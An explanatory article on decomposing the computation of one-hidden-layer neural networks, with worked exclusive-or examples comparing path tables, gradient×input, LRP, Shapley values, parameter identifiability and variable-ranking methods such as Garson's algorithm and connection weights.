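# Interpreting neural networks with one hidden layer: alternative decompositions of their computation

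## The network with one hidden layer and how it is read layer by layer

A neural network with one hidden layer is a function that turns one list of numbers into another by way of an intermediate list. The input x might hold a patient's measurements, or the brightness of every pixel in a picture. The network multiplies x by a table of numbers W, adds a list b, applies a fixed curve σ to each of the resulting numbers separately, multiplies by a second table V and adds a last list c:

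f(x) = V σ(Wx + b) + c

The entries of W and V are weights, and the entries of b and c are biases. Training automatically adjusts all of them in small steps until the outputs are close to the desired ones on a set of examples. The intermediate list σ(Wx + b) is the hidden layer, and each number in it is the activation of one hidden unit, or neuron. A unit has incoming weights (its row of W), a bias, and outgoing weights (its column of V). Its hidden-unit contribution is the amount it adds to the output, which equals its activation times its outgoing weights.

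The function is hard to interpret only because of σ. Without σ, the formula reduces to (VW)x + (Vb + c), a single linear map. The most common simple choice for σ is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For example, a unit with incoming weights (2, −1) and bias −1 computes 6 − 1 − 1 = 4 on the input (3, 1), so it outputs 4 and its gate is 1. On the input (1, 2), it computes 2 − 2 − 1 = −1, so it outputs 0 and its gate is 0.

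The meaning of the outputs depends on the task. A network that predicts a house price has one output, the price, while a network that sorts pictures into ten classes has ten. These ten raw scores are called logits, and a fixed formula converts them into probabilities.

### Why so small a network matters

Current language models are transformers, and a transformer contains dozens of these networks. A transformer represents each piece of text (a token) by a vector, which attention layers and feed-forward layers alternately update. Attention layers carry information from one token to another. Feed-forward layers, also called MLP layers, have the form above. They work on each token's vector separately and add the result to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in such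 a layer as adding its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream.

So a method that explains a one-hidden-layer network applies, in principle, to a large part of a language model. It does not explain the whole model, because earlier layers compute the x that a feed-forward layer receives, and later layers use what that layer adds.

Many recent models use a gated variant. Each hidden unit then has two incoming weight vectors, g and u, and its activation is a product:

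a(x) = s(g · x) × (u · x), with s(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

The curve s is a smooth version of the ReLU, close to zero for strongly negative z and close to z for large positive z. This design is called SwiGLU, and *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) labels its two factors "gate" and "up". The gate factor varies continuously, whereas in a ReLU unit it is either 0 or 1. The output step stays the same, but the up factor can be negative while the gate is open, so a gated unit can subtract its outgoing vector as well as add it. Researchers therefore sometimes count a unit's positive and negative activations separately, as its two poles.

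### Reading the network in two steps

The most obvious way to explain such a network is to follow the order of its computation. In this layer-wise analysis, researchers treat the hidden layer as a new description of the input and try to find out what it contains. They then treat V as a linear readout, which takes weighted sums of the hidden units' activations. To study the hidden layer, they can collect the inputs that activate a given unit most strongly, or look for directions (weighted combinations of units) that track some property of the input. The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the general procedure into three stages: taking the network apart, describing what the components do, and checking those descriptions.

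Tamura (1989), in *On Interpretations of a Feed-Forward Neural Network*, applied the approach to a network small enough to check by hand. He divided each step from one layer to the next into an affine part, y = Ax + b, and a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that maps every number to between −1 and 1.

Tamura used the singular value decomposition for the affine part. It factors any matrix as A = U D Rᵗ. The columns of R are perpendicular directions in the input space, the diagonal matrix D stretches or shrinks the input along each of them by a factor called a singular value, and U converts the result into the coordinates of the hidden units. Changing the input along a direction with singular value zero does not change the hidden layer, so any two inputs that differ only along that direction get the same output. Tamura attributed the network's ability to generalise to this invariance.

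The sigmoid has no such factorisation. Tamura instead divided the space of y into regions by the signs of the coordinates, which for two units gives the four quadrants of a plane. The sigmoid preserves the direction of vectors whose nonzero coordinates all have the same absolute value, such as (1, 1) or (1, −1). It rotates any other vector inside a quadrant towards that quadrant's diagonal, because it shrinks the larger coordinate proportionally more. Long vectors rotate further than short ones.

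His worked example is exclusive or. The two inputs are each −1 or 1, and the output should be 1 if they differ and −1 if they agree. The trained network has two hidden units with incoming weights (−1.27863, 1.27863) and (−1.42848, 1.42848). These are multiples of one another, so the singular values of the weight matrix are 2.71125 and 0, and the hidden layer receives only the difference x₂ − x₁. That difference is −2, 0 or 2, so the four possible inputs become three points on a line. A single threshold cannot separate the middle point, where x₁ and x₂ agree, from both ends.

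The biases and the sigmoid make it possible to separate the two classes with a straight cut. The biases shift the line so that its two end points have coordinates of equal sign, while its middle point has coordinates of opposite sign. The sigmoid then pulls the long end vectors towards the diagonal, which bends the line into a triangle. The readout weights are nearly opposite, at −1.90863 and 1.89593. When the inputs differ, both hidden units are near the same extreme and their contributions almost cancel, so the output bias has to supply the answer 1. When the inputs agree, the units have opposite signs and both contributions lower the output.

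Reading a network layer by layer rarely works better than it does here, partly because this hidden layer is two-dimensional and can be plotted on a page. A layer of a thousand units has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sign regions, and its singular directions are mixtures of all the inputs, with no particular reason to match anything a person could name.

### Units with several meanings

Researchers working with larger networks mostly went back to studying single units, hoping that each would stand for one thing, but many units seemed not to. The standard example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A unit that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. Sharkey and colleagues recount that researchers have found such units in both artificial networks and animal brains.

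The leading explanation has been superposition. A space with d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but it has room for many more that are nearly perpendicular. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction, which causes a little interference between them. The interference does little harm if each feature is sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, because two overlapping features then rarely occur together.

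Polysemanticity is an observation and superposition is one possible cause of it, though people often confuse the two. Suppose a network represents two concepts, p and q, with two units, and one unit carries p + q while the other carries p − q. Both units are polysemantic, but there is no superposition, because adding and subtracting the two activations recovers p and q completely. With three concepts on two units, no change of axes can recover all three. That case motivated sparse autoencoders and related tools, which learn more directions than there are units.

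In October 2026, Cammarata openly disputed how polysemantic neurons are. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, his essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread its best-known examples, some of which he had helped to find. In 2023, his own project at OpenAI had judged about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable on its most generous measure. That year, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) also rated the neurons of a small one-layer model in *Towards Monosemanticity*, and the median neuron scored 0 out of a possible 14. For the newer model Qwen3-32B, however, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main function and another 7% have two related ones. In his view, what looks like arbitrary mixing is mostly the result of neurons coming to respond to related inputs. For example, one neuron that responded to the letters "iy"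 came to respond to "diy" and later to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

He calls this a working hypothesis and the audit preliminary, and the figures need careful reading. thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, points out that the move from 1.7% to 90% does not compare like with like. A recount on the older model offers a closer comparison. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of 500 neurons sampled from GPT-2 XL. The model is the same, but the tools have changed, and perhaps the standard has too. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports an objection from Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely. The definition matters for the cat-and-car neuron, which Cammarata now reads as responding to the V-shaped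 contours that a cat's face and a car's front share. The activations alone probably cannot settle whether that is one meaning or two.

Part of the disagreement may come from examining a neuron's inputs or its outputs, but not both. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the token "John" for a question about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and for a question about the author of a Gospel (John the Evangelist). It looks polysemantic if judged only by its inputs. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This doesn't show that each neuron has one meaning, since a neuron could still contribute different things on different occasions.

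In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) proposes that superposition occurs in the residual stream, where it is needed more, but not in the hidden units, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If she is right, the hidden units of a feed-forward layer are easier to read than the vector x that enters it. She argues for this as her current belief, and the question is still open.

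### The step between the two descriptions

Suppose every unit did have one clear meaning. Layer-wise analysis would still leave a gap, because a full account of what the network represents before the nonlinearity and after it does not settle how the one became the other. Exclusive or makes the point cheaply. Here is a second network for the same task, with two ReLU units:

f(x) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − 1

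It gives 1 when the inputs differ and −1 when they agree. As in Tamura's network, only the difference of the inputs reaches the hidden layer, and no straight cut separates the two cases before the nonlinearity, but one does after it. A layer-by-layer summary in those terms fits both networks. But in this network exactly one unit is on when the inputs differ and none when they agree, whereas in Tamura's both units are strongly active when the inputs differ and cancel each other out.

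Sharkey and colleagues see this as a broad problem with current work, in which researchers focus on structure in the activations and give little attention to how the weights compute that structure. The mechanism acts on or produces directions in a hidden layer. An explanation of the mechanism has to connect inputs to outputs through the nonlinearity.

### What a decomposition is and how to test one

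A decomposition of a network is a way of writing its output as a sum of parts,

f(x) = p₁(x) + p₂(x) + … + pₙ(x),

where each part belongs to something a person can examine by itself. The parts may belong to hidden units, to input variables, to routes through the network, to pieces of the weights or to training examples. Several of these choices are algebraically equivalent, and they still lead to different explanations. Since the algebra does not pick a winner, the comparison has to rest on other tests.

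The simplest criterion is exactness, meaning that the parts add up to the network's output. A sum over hidden units is exact by construction. Learned replacements generally leave an error, which can be large. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which inserting a sparse autoencoder with 16 million learned directions into GPT-4 reduced its performance to that of a model with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. A linear function of the original activations predicts much of the error, so it is not pure noise. Anyone using an inexact decomposition has to treat the error as an additional part, usually one that nobody can interpret.

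An exact sum of a million terms explains little, so it also matters how few parts are active on a given input. "Few" can mean a small share or a small count, and the two can move in opposite directions. Tigges and colleagues kept only a model's most active neurons on each token and set the rest to zero. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated this on 23 open models and measured how many neurons had to be kept for the loss (the measure of prediction error) to stay within 2.9% of the original. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed rose about twentyfold. Whether the largest model is sparser therefore depends on whether the reader cares about the share or the count.

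Aiming for as few active parts as possible on each example can also make a decomposition useless. A decomposition with a separate part for every example in the data would be exact and as sparse as possible, but it would amount to a copy of the data. Each part therefore has to be readable, meaning that a short description should let someone predict when the part is active and what it adds. This is a stricter test than whether the description sounds plausible, because people easily find a story that fits a handful of examples, and some methods find sensible-looking parts even in networks with random weights.

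Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the network computes. Researchers usually check it by intervening on the network. If an explanation is right that a hidden unit performs a task, switching that unit off should impair that task and leave others mostly unaffected. Shone and Dunlap tested their claims by switching neurons off and by moving their outputs to other layers. An exact decomposition is not necessarily faithful, because adding a quantity to one part and subtracting it from another leaves the sum correct even though neither part now matches anything in the network.

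A last test is stability, meaning whether the same parts appear when the network is retrained from a different random start. The comparison has to ignore changes that don't affect f, such as swapping hidden units, or doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights. If a method learns its parts from data, the choice of data also matters. Sharkey and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders trained on general text mostly lacked a good direction for a model's refusal of harmful requests, while those trained on chat transcripts had one. They count this against the method, which researchers had hoped would find the fundamental units of a network's computation.

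## One small network written in four equivalent ways

A network with two inputs and two hidden units is small enough to take apart completely by hand:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Both units have incoming weights (1, 1). Unit 1 has bias 0 and outgoing weight 1, and unit 2 has bias −1 and outgoing weight −2. The output bias is 0. If each input is 0 or 1, the network computes exclusive or, the task Tamura studied. The output is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise.

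### Layer by layer

| Input | Before the ReLU | Hidden layer | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, −1) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 0 |

As in the earlier exclusive-or networks, a single threshold can separate the two classes in the hidden layer but not in the input space. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce the same hidden vector, and the linear readout h₁ − 2h₂ is 1 for these inputs and 0 for the other two. The units are also easy to describe, since unit 1 counts the ones in the input and unit 2 is active only if there are two.

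The ReLU changes only one number in the table, the −1 in the top row. Without it, the network would compute 2 − x₁ − x₂, which gives 2, 1, 1 and 0. Only the output for (0, 0) is wrong, and the ReLU lowers it from 2 to 0. Someone who had read that unit 2 detects two ones would probably have expected the ReLU to change the output for (1, 1) instead.

### The table of paths

A path runs from one input through one hidden unit to the output. Its contribution is a product of four numbers: outgoing weight × gate × incoming weight × input. Each unit's bias also has a path, which starts at the unit itself and contributes outgoing weight × gate × bias. On the input (1, 1) both gates are 1, and the contributions are:

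| | From x₁ | From x₂ | From the bias | Hidden-unit contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Unit 2 | −2 | −2 | 2 | −2 |
| Feature contribution | −1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |

Each row sums to one hidden unit's contribution, and each column sums to the contribution of one input (or of the biases). The row sums add up to 0, the network's output, and so do the column sums.

The same table exists for every ReLU network, because ReLU(z) equals z times the gate. Writing gⱼ(x) for the gate of unit j, output k is

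fₖ(x) = cₖ + Σⱼ Vₖⱼ gⱼ(x) (bⱼ + Σᵢ Wⱼᵢ xᵢ)

and multiplying out the brackets gives one term per path. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, prove a version for networks of any depth without biases. Stock and Gribonval (2021), in *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability*, include the bias paths. The attraction of this form is that the weights along a path stay fixed while only the input and the gates vary. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2021), in *Disentangling Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units using Duality*, contrast it with the layer-wise form, where linear and nonlinear steps alternate.

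The full table becomes too large to read as the network grows. A network with 784 input pixels and 100 hidden units has 78,400 paths from pixels to each output. In practice people read the row sums or the column sums, and both hide cancellation. In this example, the column for x₁ sums to −1, which doesn't show that one unit added 1 and the other subtracted 2.

### Column sums and the gradient

If the inputs move slightly away from (1, 1), both gates stay at 1 and the network equals 2 − x₁ − x₂. Its slope in x₁ is −1. The same slope comes from adding outgoing weight × gate × incoming weight over the units, 1 − 2 = −1. The column sum is therefore the input times the slope:

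feature contribution of xᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

This holds in any ReLU network, at any input where no unit's pre-activation (the number that enters the ReLU) is zero. The bias column, including the output bias, sums to the rest of the output. Slopes depend only on the function a network computes, so two ReLU networks that agree in a small neighbourhood of x have the same column sums there, however different their weights are. Someone who could query the network but not see its weights could still measure these sums.

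This attribution is known as gradient × input. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead passes the output backwards through the network, giving each unit or input a share in proportion to what it sent forward. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) proves that the common ε version of LRP equals gradient × input if every nonlinearity is a ReLU. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) derives the same equivalence differently.

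For example, when the input is (1, 0.9), the output is 0.1, the sum of 1.9 from unit 1 and −1.8 from unit 2. LRP multiplies the output by each unit's share of it, 1.9/0.1 and −1.8/0.1, which gives 1.9 and −1.8 again. It then divides unit 2's −1.8 in proportion to the terms of that unit's pre-activation, 1 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.9. This gives −2 to x₁, −1.8 to x₂ and +2 to the bias, which equal the path contributions.

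The ε is a small number added to each denominator to prevent division by zero. At (1, 1), for example, the output is 0, so the shares would be undefined without ε. The equivalence holds only while ε is negligible. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) uses ε = 0.1 at every layer and reports scores that resemble gradient × input. In the small network, that setting would change the contribution of x₁ at (1, 0.9) from −1 to −0.425.

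The column sums also jump where a unit switches on. Three of the four exclusive-or inputs lie exactly on such a boundary. Unit 1 switches on at (0, 0), and unit 2 at (1, 0) and (0, 1). At (1, −0.01), unit 2 is off and x₁ contributes +1. At (1, 0.01), unit 2 is on, x₁ contributes −1, and the bias column has risen from 0 to 2. The output is 0.99 at both points. At (1, 0), the slope is undefined, so the attribution depends on a convention. Lakshminarayanan and Singh count a gate as on only when the pre-activation is positive, which gives x₁ a contribution of +1.

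The row sums do not jump in this way. When unit 2 switches on at (1, 0), x₁ adds −2 and the bias adds +2, so the unit still contributes 0. An explanation by units is therefore stable here, while in an explanation by inputs the sign of an input's contribution can reverse.

### Shapley values on the same input

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. *Shapley Explanation Networks* (Wang, Wang and Inouye, 2021) describes a version that compares an input with a chosen reference. It switches the variables from their reference values to their actual values one at a time, records how much the output changes at each step, and averages each variable's changes over all possible orders.

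The inputs can be switched from the reference (0, 0) to (1, 1) in two orders. If x₁ switches first, the output rises from 0 to 1, and switching x₂ then lowers it back to 0, so x₁ receives +1 and x₂ receives −1. The other order swaps these values, so each input's average is 0. Gradient × input gave −1 for each.

The Shapley values add up to f(1, 1) − f(0, 0) = 0, and the column sums add up to f(1, 1) once the bias column is included. The two attributions differ because they start from different values at the origin. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) describes gradient × input as a first-order approximation with zero as its baseline, which amounts to extending the straight piece around x back to the origin. That piece, 2 − x₁ − x₂, equals 2 at the origin, whereas the network's output there is 0. Gradient × input therefore divides 0 − 2 = −2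 between the inputs, while Shapley divides 0 − 0 = 0.

Wang and colleagues prove that Shapley values pass through linear maps, so the values for the whole network are sums of the values for its hidden units. Unit 1 gives 1 and 1 under both methods. Unit 2 contributes −2 in total, which Shapley divides into −1 and −1, while the path table has −2, −2 and a bias term of +2. The methods differ only in whether they count the threshold of unit 2 as a separate part or absorb it into the inputs.

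Changing either input alone from 1 to 0 raises the output from 0 to 1, which matches the values −1 and −1. But those values also imply that changing both inputs raises the output by 2, and it stays at 0. The Shapley values match the joint change but neither of the single changes. No pair of numbers could match all three, because the effect of each input depends on the other.

In this case, the hidden units describe the computation better than an attribution with one number per input, which has no separate term for the interaction between inputs. Relative to (0, 0), each input on its own adds 1, and their interaction subtracts 2 when both are present. Unit 1 then contributes the sum of the separate effects, +2, and unit 2 contributes the interaction, −2.

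The Shapley values also depend on the choice of reference. With (0.5, 0.5) as the reference, the values for (1, 1) become −0.5 and −0.5. Calculating them exactly takes a lot of computation, because the number of input combinations doubles with each added variable and passes a billion at 30 variables.

### Unit contributions depend on the weights

Swapping the hidden units only swaps the rows of the path table, and rescaling a unit by a positive factor leaves the table unchanged. For example, if unit 2 had incoming weights (2, 2), bias −2 and outgoing weight −1, its row would still be −2, −2 and +2. Stock and Gribonval prove that such rescaling never changes the product of weights along any path, in a network of any depth. This makes path tables safer than raw weights for comparing two networks.

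Another change leaves the function intact but alters what the units do. For every number z,

ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z)

Applying this to unit 2 gives

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) + 2 − 2x₁ − 2x₂

The last three terms form a linear path that bypasses the hidden layer. On (1, 1), the new unit 2 is off and contributes 0, while the linear path contributes −2. On (0, 0), where both original units contributed 0, the new unit 2 contributes −2 and the linear path cancels it by contributing +2. The column sums, including the linear path, are the same as before.

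An ordinary network can achieve the same thing without a bypass if it has a third hidden unit. With s = x₁ + x₂,

f = −ReLU(s) + 2·ReLU(−s) − 2·ReLU(1 − s) + 2

for every possible input. On (1, 1) the unit that computes ReLU(s) now contributes −2, where the identical unit in the original network contributed +2. The other two units contribute 0, and the output bias supplies the remaining 2.

Switching off units can distinguish these networks even though their outputs match. Removing unit 2 from the original network raises the output for (1, 1) from 0 to 2. Removing the unit ReLU(1 − s) from the three-unit network doesn't change the output for (1, 1) but raises the output for (0, 0). So a claim about which unit lowers the output applies only to a particular set of weights, and testing it requires intervening on those weights or the activations they produce.

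Duplicate units allow even more ways to write the same function, because when two units have the same incoming weights and bias, only the sum of their outgoing weights affects the output. We could replace unit 1 with two copies whose outgoing weights are 5 and −4, and they would contribute +10 and −8 on (1, 1). Large opposing contributions like these can come from how the network is written rather than from any conflict in the function.

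### Recovering the weights from the function

The worked network has none of this freedom, because it has exactly two hidden units and no linear bypass. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) explains the principle behind recovering a network's parameters from its function. The function bends where a unit's pre-activation changes sign, so the position of the bend gives information about that unit's weights and bias.

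The function f has slope (0, 0) where s is below 0, (1, 1) where s is between 0 and 1, and (−1, −1) where s is above 1. The bends at s = 0 and s = 1 need one unit each. The slope changes by (1, 1) at s = 0 and by (−2, −2) at s = 1. These changes determine the product of each unit's outgoing and incoming weights, apart from its sign, but not which side of its bend the unit is active on.

Where s is below 0, reversing unit 1 would give the slope (−1, −1), reversing unit 2 would give (2, 2), and reversing both would give (1, 1). The actual slope there is (0, 0), so neither unit is reversed. Every two-unit network that computes f is therefore the original with its units swapped or rescaled.

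Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, gives a general condition of this kind for networks with one output. Every outgoing weight must be nonzero, and no two units may bend along the same line (or hyperplane, with more inputs). In addition, when each unit's incoming weight vector is multiplied by its outgoing weight, no selection of the resulting vectors may add up to zero, even after reversing the signs of some. In the worked network these vectors are (1, 1) and (−2, −2), which meet this requirement. Ramakrishnan also proves that an arbitrarily small change to any network's weights can produce a network with no symmetries beyond swapping and rescaling. The exceptions all come from simple redundancies, such as unused or duplicate units, or from the identity ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z.

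Those exceptions can be striking. Stock and Gribonval give a pair of two-unit networks with a single input:

ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x − 1) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x) − 1

At x = 0.5 both units on the left are off and both units on the right are on. Ramakrishnan has a similar pair with two inputs and three units:

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + ReLU(−x₁ − 1) + ReLU(−x₂ − 1) − 6
= ReLU(2 − x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + 1) + ReLU(x₂ + 1) − 10

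At (0, 0), every unit is off in one network and on in the other. In each pair, each network's incoming weight vectors sum to zero, so reversing all the units leaves no linear term.

Published statements of the rule have sometimes been too broad. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) reports a theorem that one-hidden-layer ReLU networks have only the swapping and rescaling symmetries unless two units share a bend. Both pairs contradict the theorem as worded. Ramakrishnan presents the three-unit pair as a counterexample to a lemma in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023). That paper's experiments on randomly initialised networks suggest that symmetries beyond swapping and rescaling become rarer as width and input dimension grow, and more common as depth grows.

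Recovery also depends on which inputs are available. The two-unit network

−ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(1 − s) + 2

has the same output as f wherever s is at least 0, which includes all four exclusive-or inputs. It differs only where s is negative. Stock and Gribonval prove that a bounded set of inputs is enough to recover a one-hidden-layer network exactly when no two units share a bend and no group of units has outgoing-times-incoming weights that sum to zero. The worked network satisfies this, but the set must contain inputs with negative s. Real data may never include them. Pixel brightness, for example, is usually recorded as a nonnegative number, so two networks could agree on every possible picture and still have different unit contributions.

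Less is known about deeper networks. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, show that recoverable weights exist for every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer. They also show that the number of independent ways to vary the function is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units, because rescaling removes one degree of freedom per hidden unit. For the architecture of the worked network, this gives 9 − 2 = 7. But they also construct deep networks that have extra symmetries even though no unit can be removed, and *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) describes the general case beyond one hidden layer as largely uncharacterised.

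Networks with different numbers of layers can compute the same function. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) gives a pair of equivalent networks, one with a single hidden layer and the other with two. In a simple case, ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)), which has two hidden layers, equals ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), which has one, for every x.

### Smooth activations

The path table only requires a number that multiplies each pre-activation z to give its activation σ(z). For a ReLU, this number is the gate. For any other activation function, it is the ratio σ(z)/z, and the sum over paths remains exact as long as z is not zero. Ancona and colleagues show that ε-LRP follows this rule, in effect multiplying each input by a gradient in which σ(z)/z replaces the slope σ′(z).

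For a ReLU the ratio and the slope are the same number, so the column sums add up to the output and also predict the effect of small input changes. For smooth activations the two numbers differ. A tanh unit (an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1) with z = 2 has a ratio of about 0.48 and a slope of about 0.07. Predicting the effect of small changes then requires the slope, but only column sums that use the ratio add up to the output. An outside observer can also no longer calculate these ratio-based sums from the output and its slope at x.

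The table also becomes denser, because a smooth unit almost always leaves its paths with nonzero weight, whereas a ReLU that is off removes all of its paths.

Curves that do not pass through the origin cause a worse problem. The softplus curve, log(1 + eᶻ), is about 0.698 at z = 0.01, so its ratio is about 70. If a softplus unit has the weights and bias of unit 2 and receives the input (0.51, 0.5), its path contributions before the outgoing weight are about 35.6, 34.9 and −69.8, although its activation is only 0.698. Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP failed to give meaningful attributions with softplus and sigmoid activations, and they suspect this growth near zero is the reason. Tanh avoids this growth because its ratio approaches 1 at the origin.

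Tanh networks have the advantage that, under known conditions, the function they compute determines their weights up to swapping units and flipping signs, as the survey of parameter symmetries reports. Flipping the signs of a unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights together leaves its contribution unchanged, so the function also determines the unit contributions. Not every smooth activation guarantees this. The smooth curve s in SwiGLU's gate factor satisfies s(z) = z + s(−z), so a linear path can compensate for reversing the sign of an ordinary hidden unit's input with this activation, just as it can with ReLU.

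## Ranking input variables in small prediction networks

Ecologists, hydrologists and business researchers have used networks with one hidden layer as a flexible form of regression. Such a network might predict the number of fish in a river from its temperature, depth and flow. The researchers usually wanted to know which variables mattered most. A linear regression has one coefficient per variable, but in a network each variable affects the output through every hidden unit, so no single weight measures its effect.

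Networks with linear activations are an exception. Such a network is a linear model, so *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* reads each variable's contribution directly from the product of the two weight matrices. The two best-known ranking methods apply the same idea to networks with nonlinear units. Both methods use only the incoming and outgoing weights, so they ignore the biases and the data.

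### Garson's algorithm

Garson (1991) treated each hidden unit's outgoing weight as an amount to share out among the inputs. For a network with one output, the calculation has four steps:

1. For each hidden unit, divide the absolute value of each incoming weight by the sum of the absolute values of all that unit's incoming weights.
2. Multiply these shares by the absolute value of the unit's outgoing weight.
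3. For each input, add the results over all hidden units.
4. Divide by the total for all inputs, so that the scores add up to 1.

The absolute values cause trouble when two paths from the same input cancel. Take the network

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(3x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(3x₁ − x₂)

In both units, x₁ has three quarters of the absolute incoming weight and x₂ has one quarter. Both outgoing weights have absolute value 1, so the totals are 1.5 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂, which gives Garson's scores of 75% and 25%. But whenever both units are on, the two 3x₁ terms cancel and the network computes 2x₂, so a small change in x₁ has no effect on the output.

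Different publications also give different formulas under Garson's name. *An empirical measure of element contribution in neural networks* (Mak and Blanning, 1998) and *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment* keep the outgoing weight, as in step 2. In other versions, the outgoing weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator of each share, so it cancels. These include the formula in *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks for Hydrological Prediction* (Kingston, Maier and Lambert) and the code in *Variable importance using Garson's algorithm*, from the R package NeuralNetTools. *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization* prints the long formula, then simplifies it to one without outgoing weights.

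Without the outgoing weights, Garson's algorithm counts a unit that adds almost nothing to the output as much as one that dominates it. The version that includes these weights depends on how the units of a ReLU network are scaled. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weight leaves the function unchanged, but halves the importance that the unit distributes among the inputs. Because "Garson's algorithm" can refer to either version, a reader needs to check the formula before comparing results.

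### Signed connection weights

Olden and Jackson (2002) kept the signs. Their score for input i is the sum, over the hidden units, of incoming weight times outgoing weight:

Cᵢ = Σⱼ vⱼ wⱼᵢ

In the example, x₁ scores 3 − 3 = 0 and x₂ scores 1 + 1 = 2, which reverses Garson's ranking. These scores are the column sums of the path table with every gate and input set to 1. They show the direction of an effect as well as its size, and rescaling a ReLU unit doesn't change them. Before 2002, Mak and Blanning had already described a similar measure by Yoon and colleagues, which divides the same signed sum by a total over the inputs.

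Olden and Jackson added a significance test. They shuffled the target values, which destroys any real relationship between inputs and output, and retrained the network many times on the shuffled data. Kingston and colleagues, using a variation of this procedure, counted an input as significant if its connection weight exceeded 95% of its weights in the shuffled runs. They then removed the insignificant inputs and hidden units and started again.

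Cancelling paths also occur in trained networks. Mak and Blanning trained a network with three hidden units to reproduce the judgments of 36 business students on whether a company should launch a new product. The students considered seven yes-or-no variables. One hidden unit pushed the output towards a launch when the company was dominant in its industry but financially weak, and another did so when it was financially strong but not dominant. Financial strength therefore lowered the output through one unit and raised it through the other. Garson's method ranked financial strength second of the seven variables, while both signed measures in the comparison ranked the cost of developing the market second. Mak and Blanning attribute the difference to how the formulas normalise, but the cancellation seems at least as likely a cause.

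All three network measures ranked the company's market position first, while logistic regression, discriminant analysis and a decision-tree method ranked expected growth in demand first. Nobody knew the correct ranking, so the comparison could not show which group of methods was right.

### A simulation with known answers

Ecologists had the same difficulty. A 2003 article in *Ecological Modelling* compared eight ranking methods on a real dataset, where the true importance of the variables was unknown. Olden, Joy and Death responded in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance* (2004) by generating artificial data with numerical relationships they set themselves, so they could compare each method's ranking with the true one.

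The connection weights method had an average similarity of 0.92 to the true ranking, while the other methods scored between 0.28 and 0.74. It was the only method that consistently ranked every variable correctly. The others ranked only the first few correctly, or none. Garson's algorithm did worst, although it was then the most common method in the ecological literature.

The simulation is good evidence against Garson's algorithm but weaker evidence that connection weights describe a network faithfully. The true ranking was a property of the data rather than of the trained network, so the simulation tested the network and the score together. The result also depends on the relationships in the data. A signed sum can easily rank the variables correctly if each one moves the output in one direction, by an amount that doesn't depend on the others, but this would be much harder if some variables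 determined whether others mattered.

Kingston and colleagues also used data with a known answer, a time series in which each value depended on three earlier ones:

xₜ = 0.3xₜ₋₁ − 0.6xₜ₋₄ − 0.5xₜ₋₉ + noise

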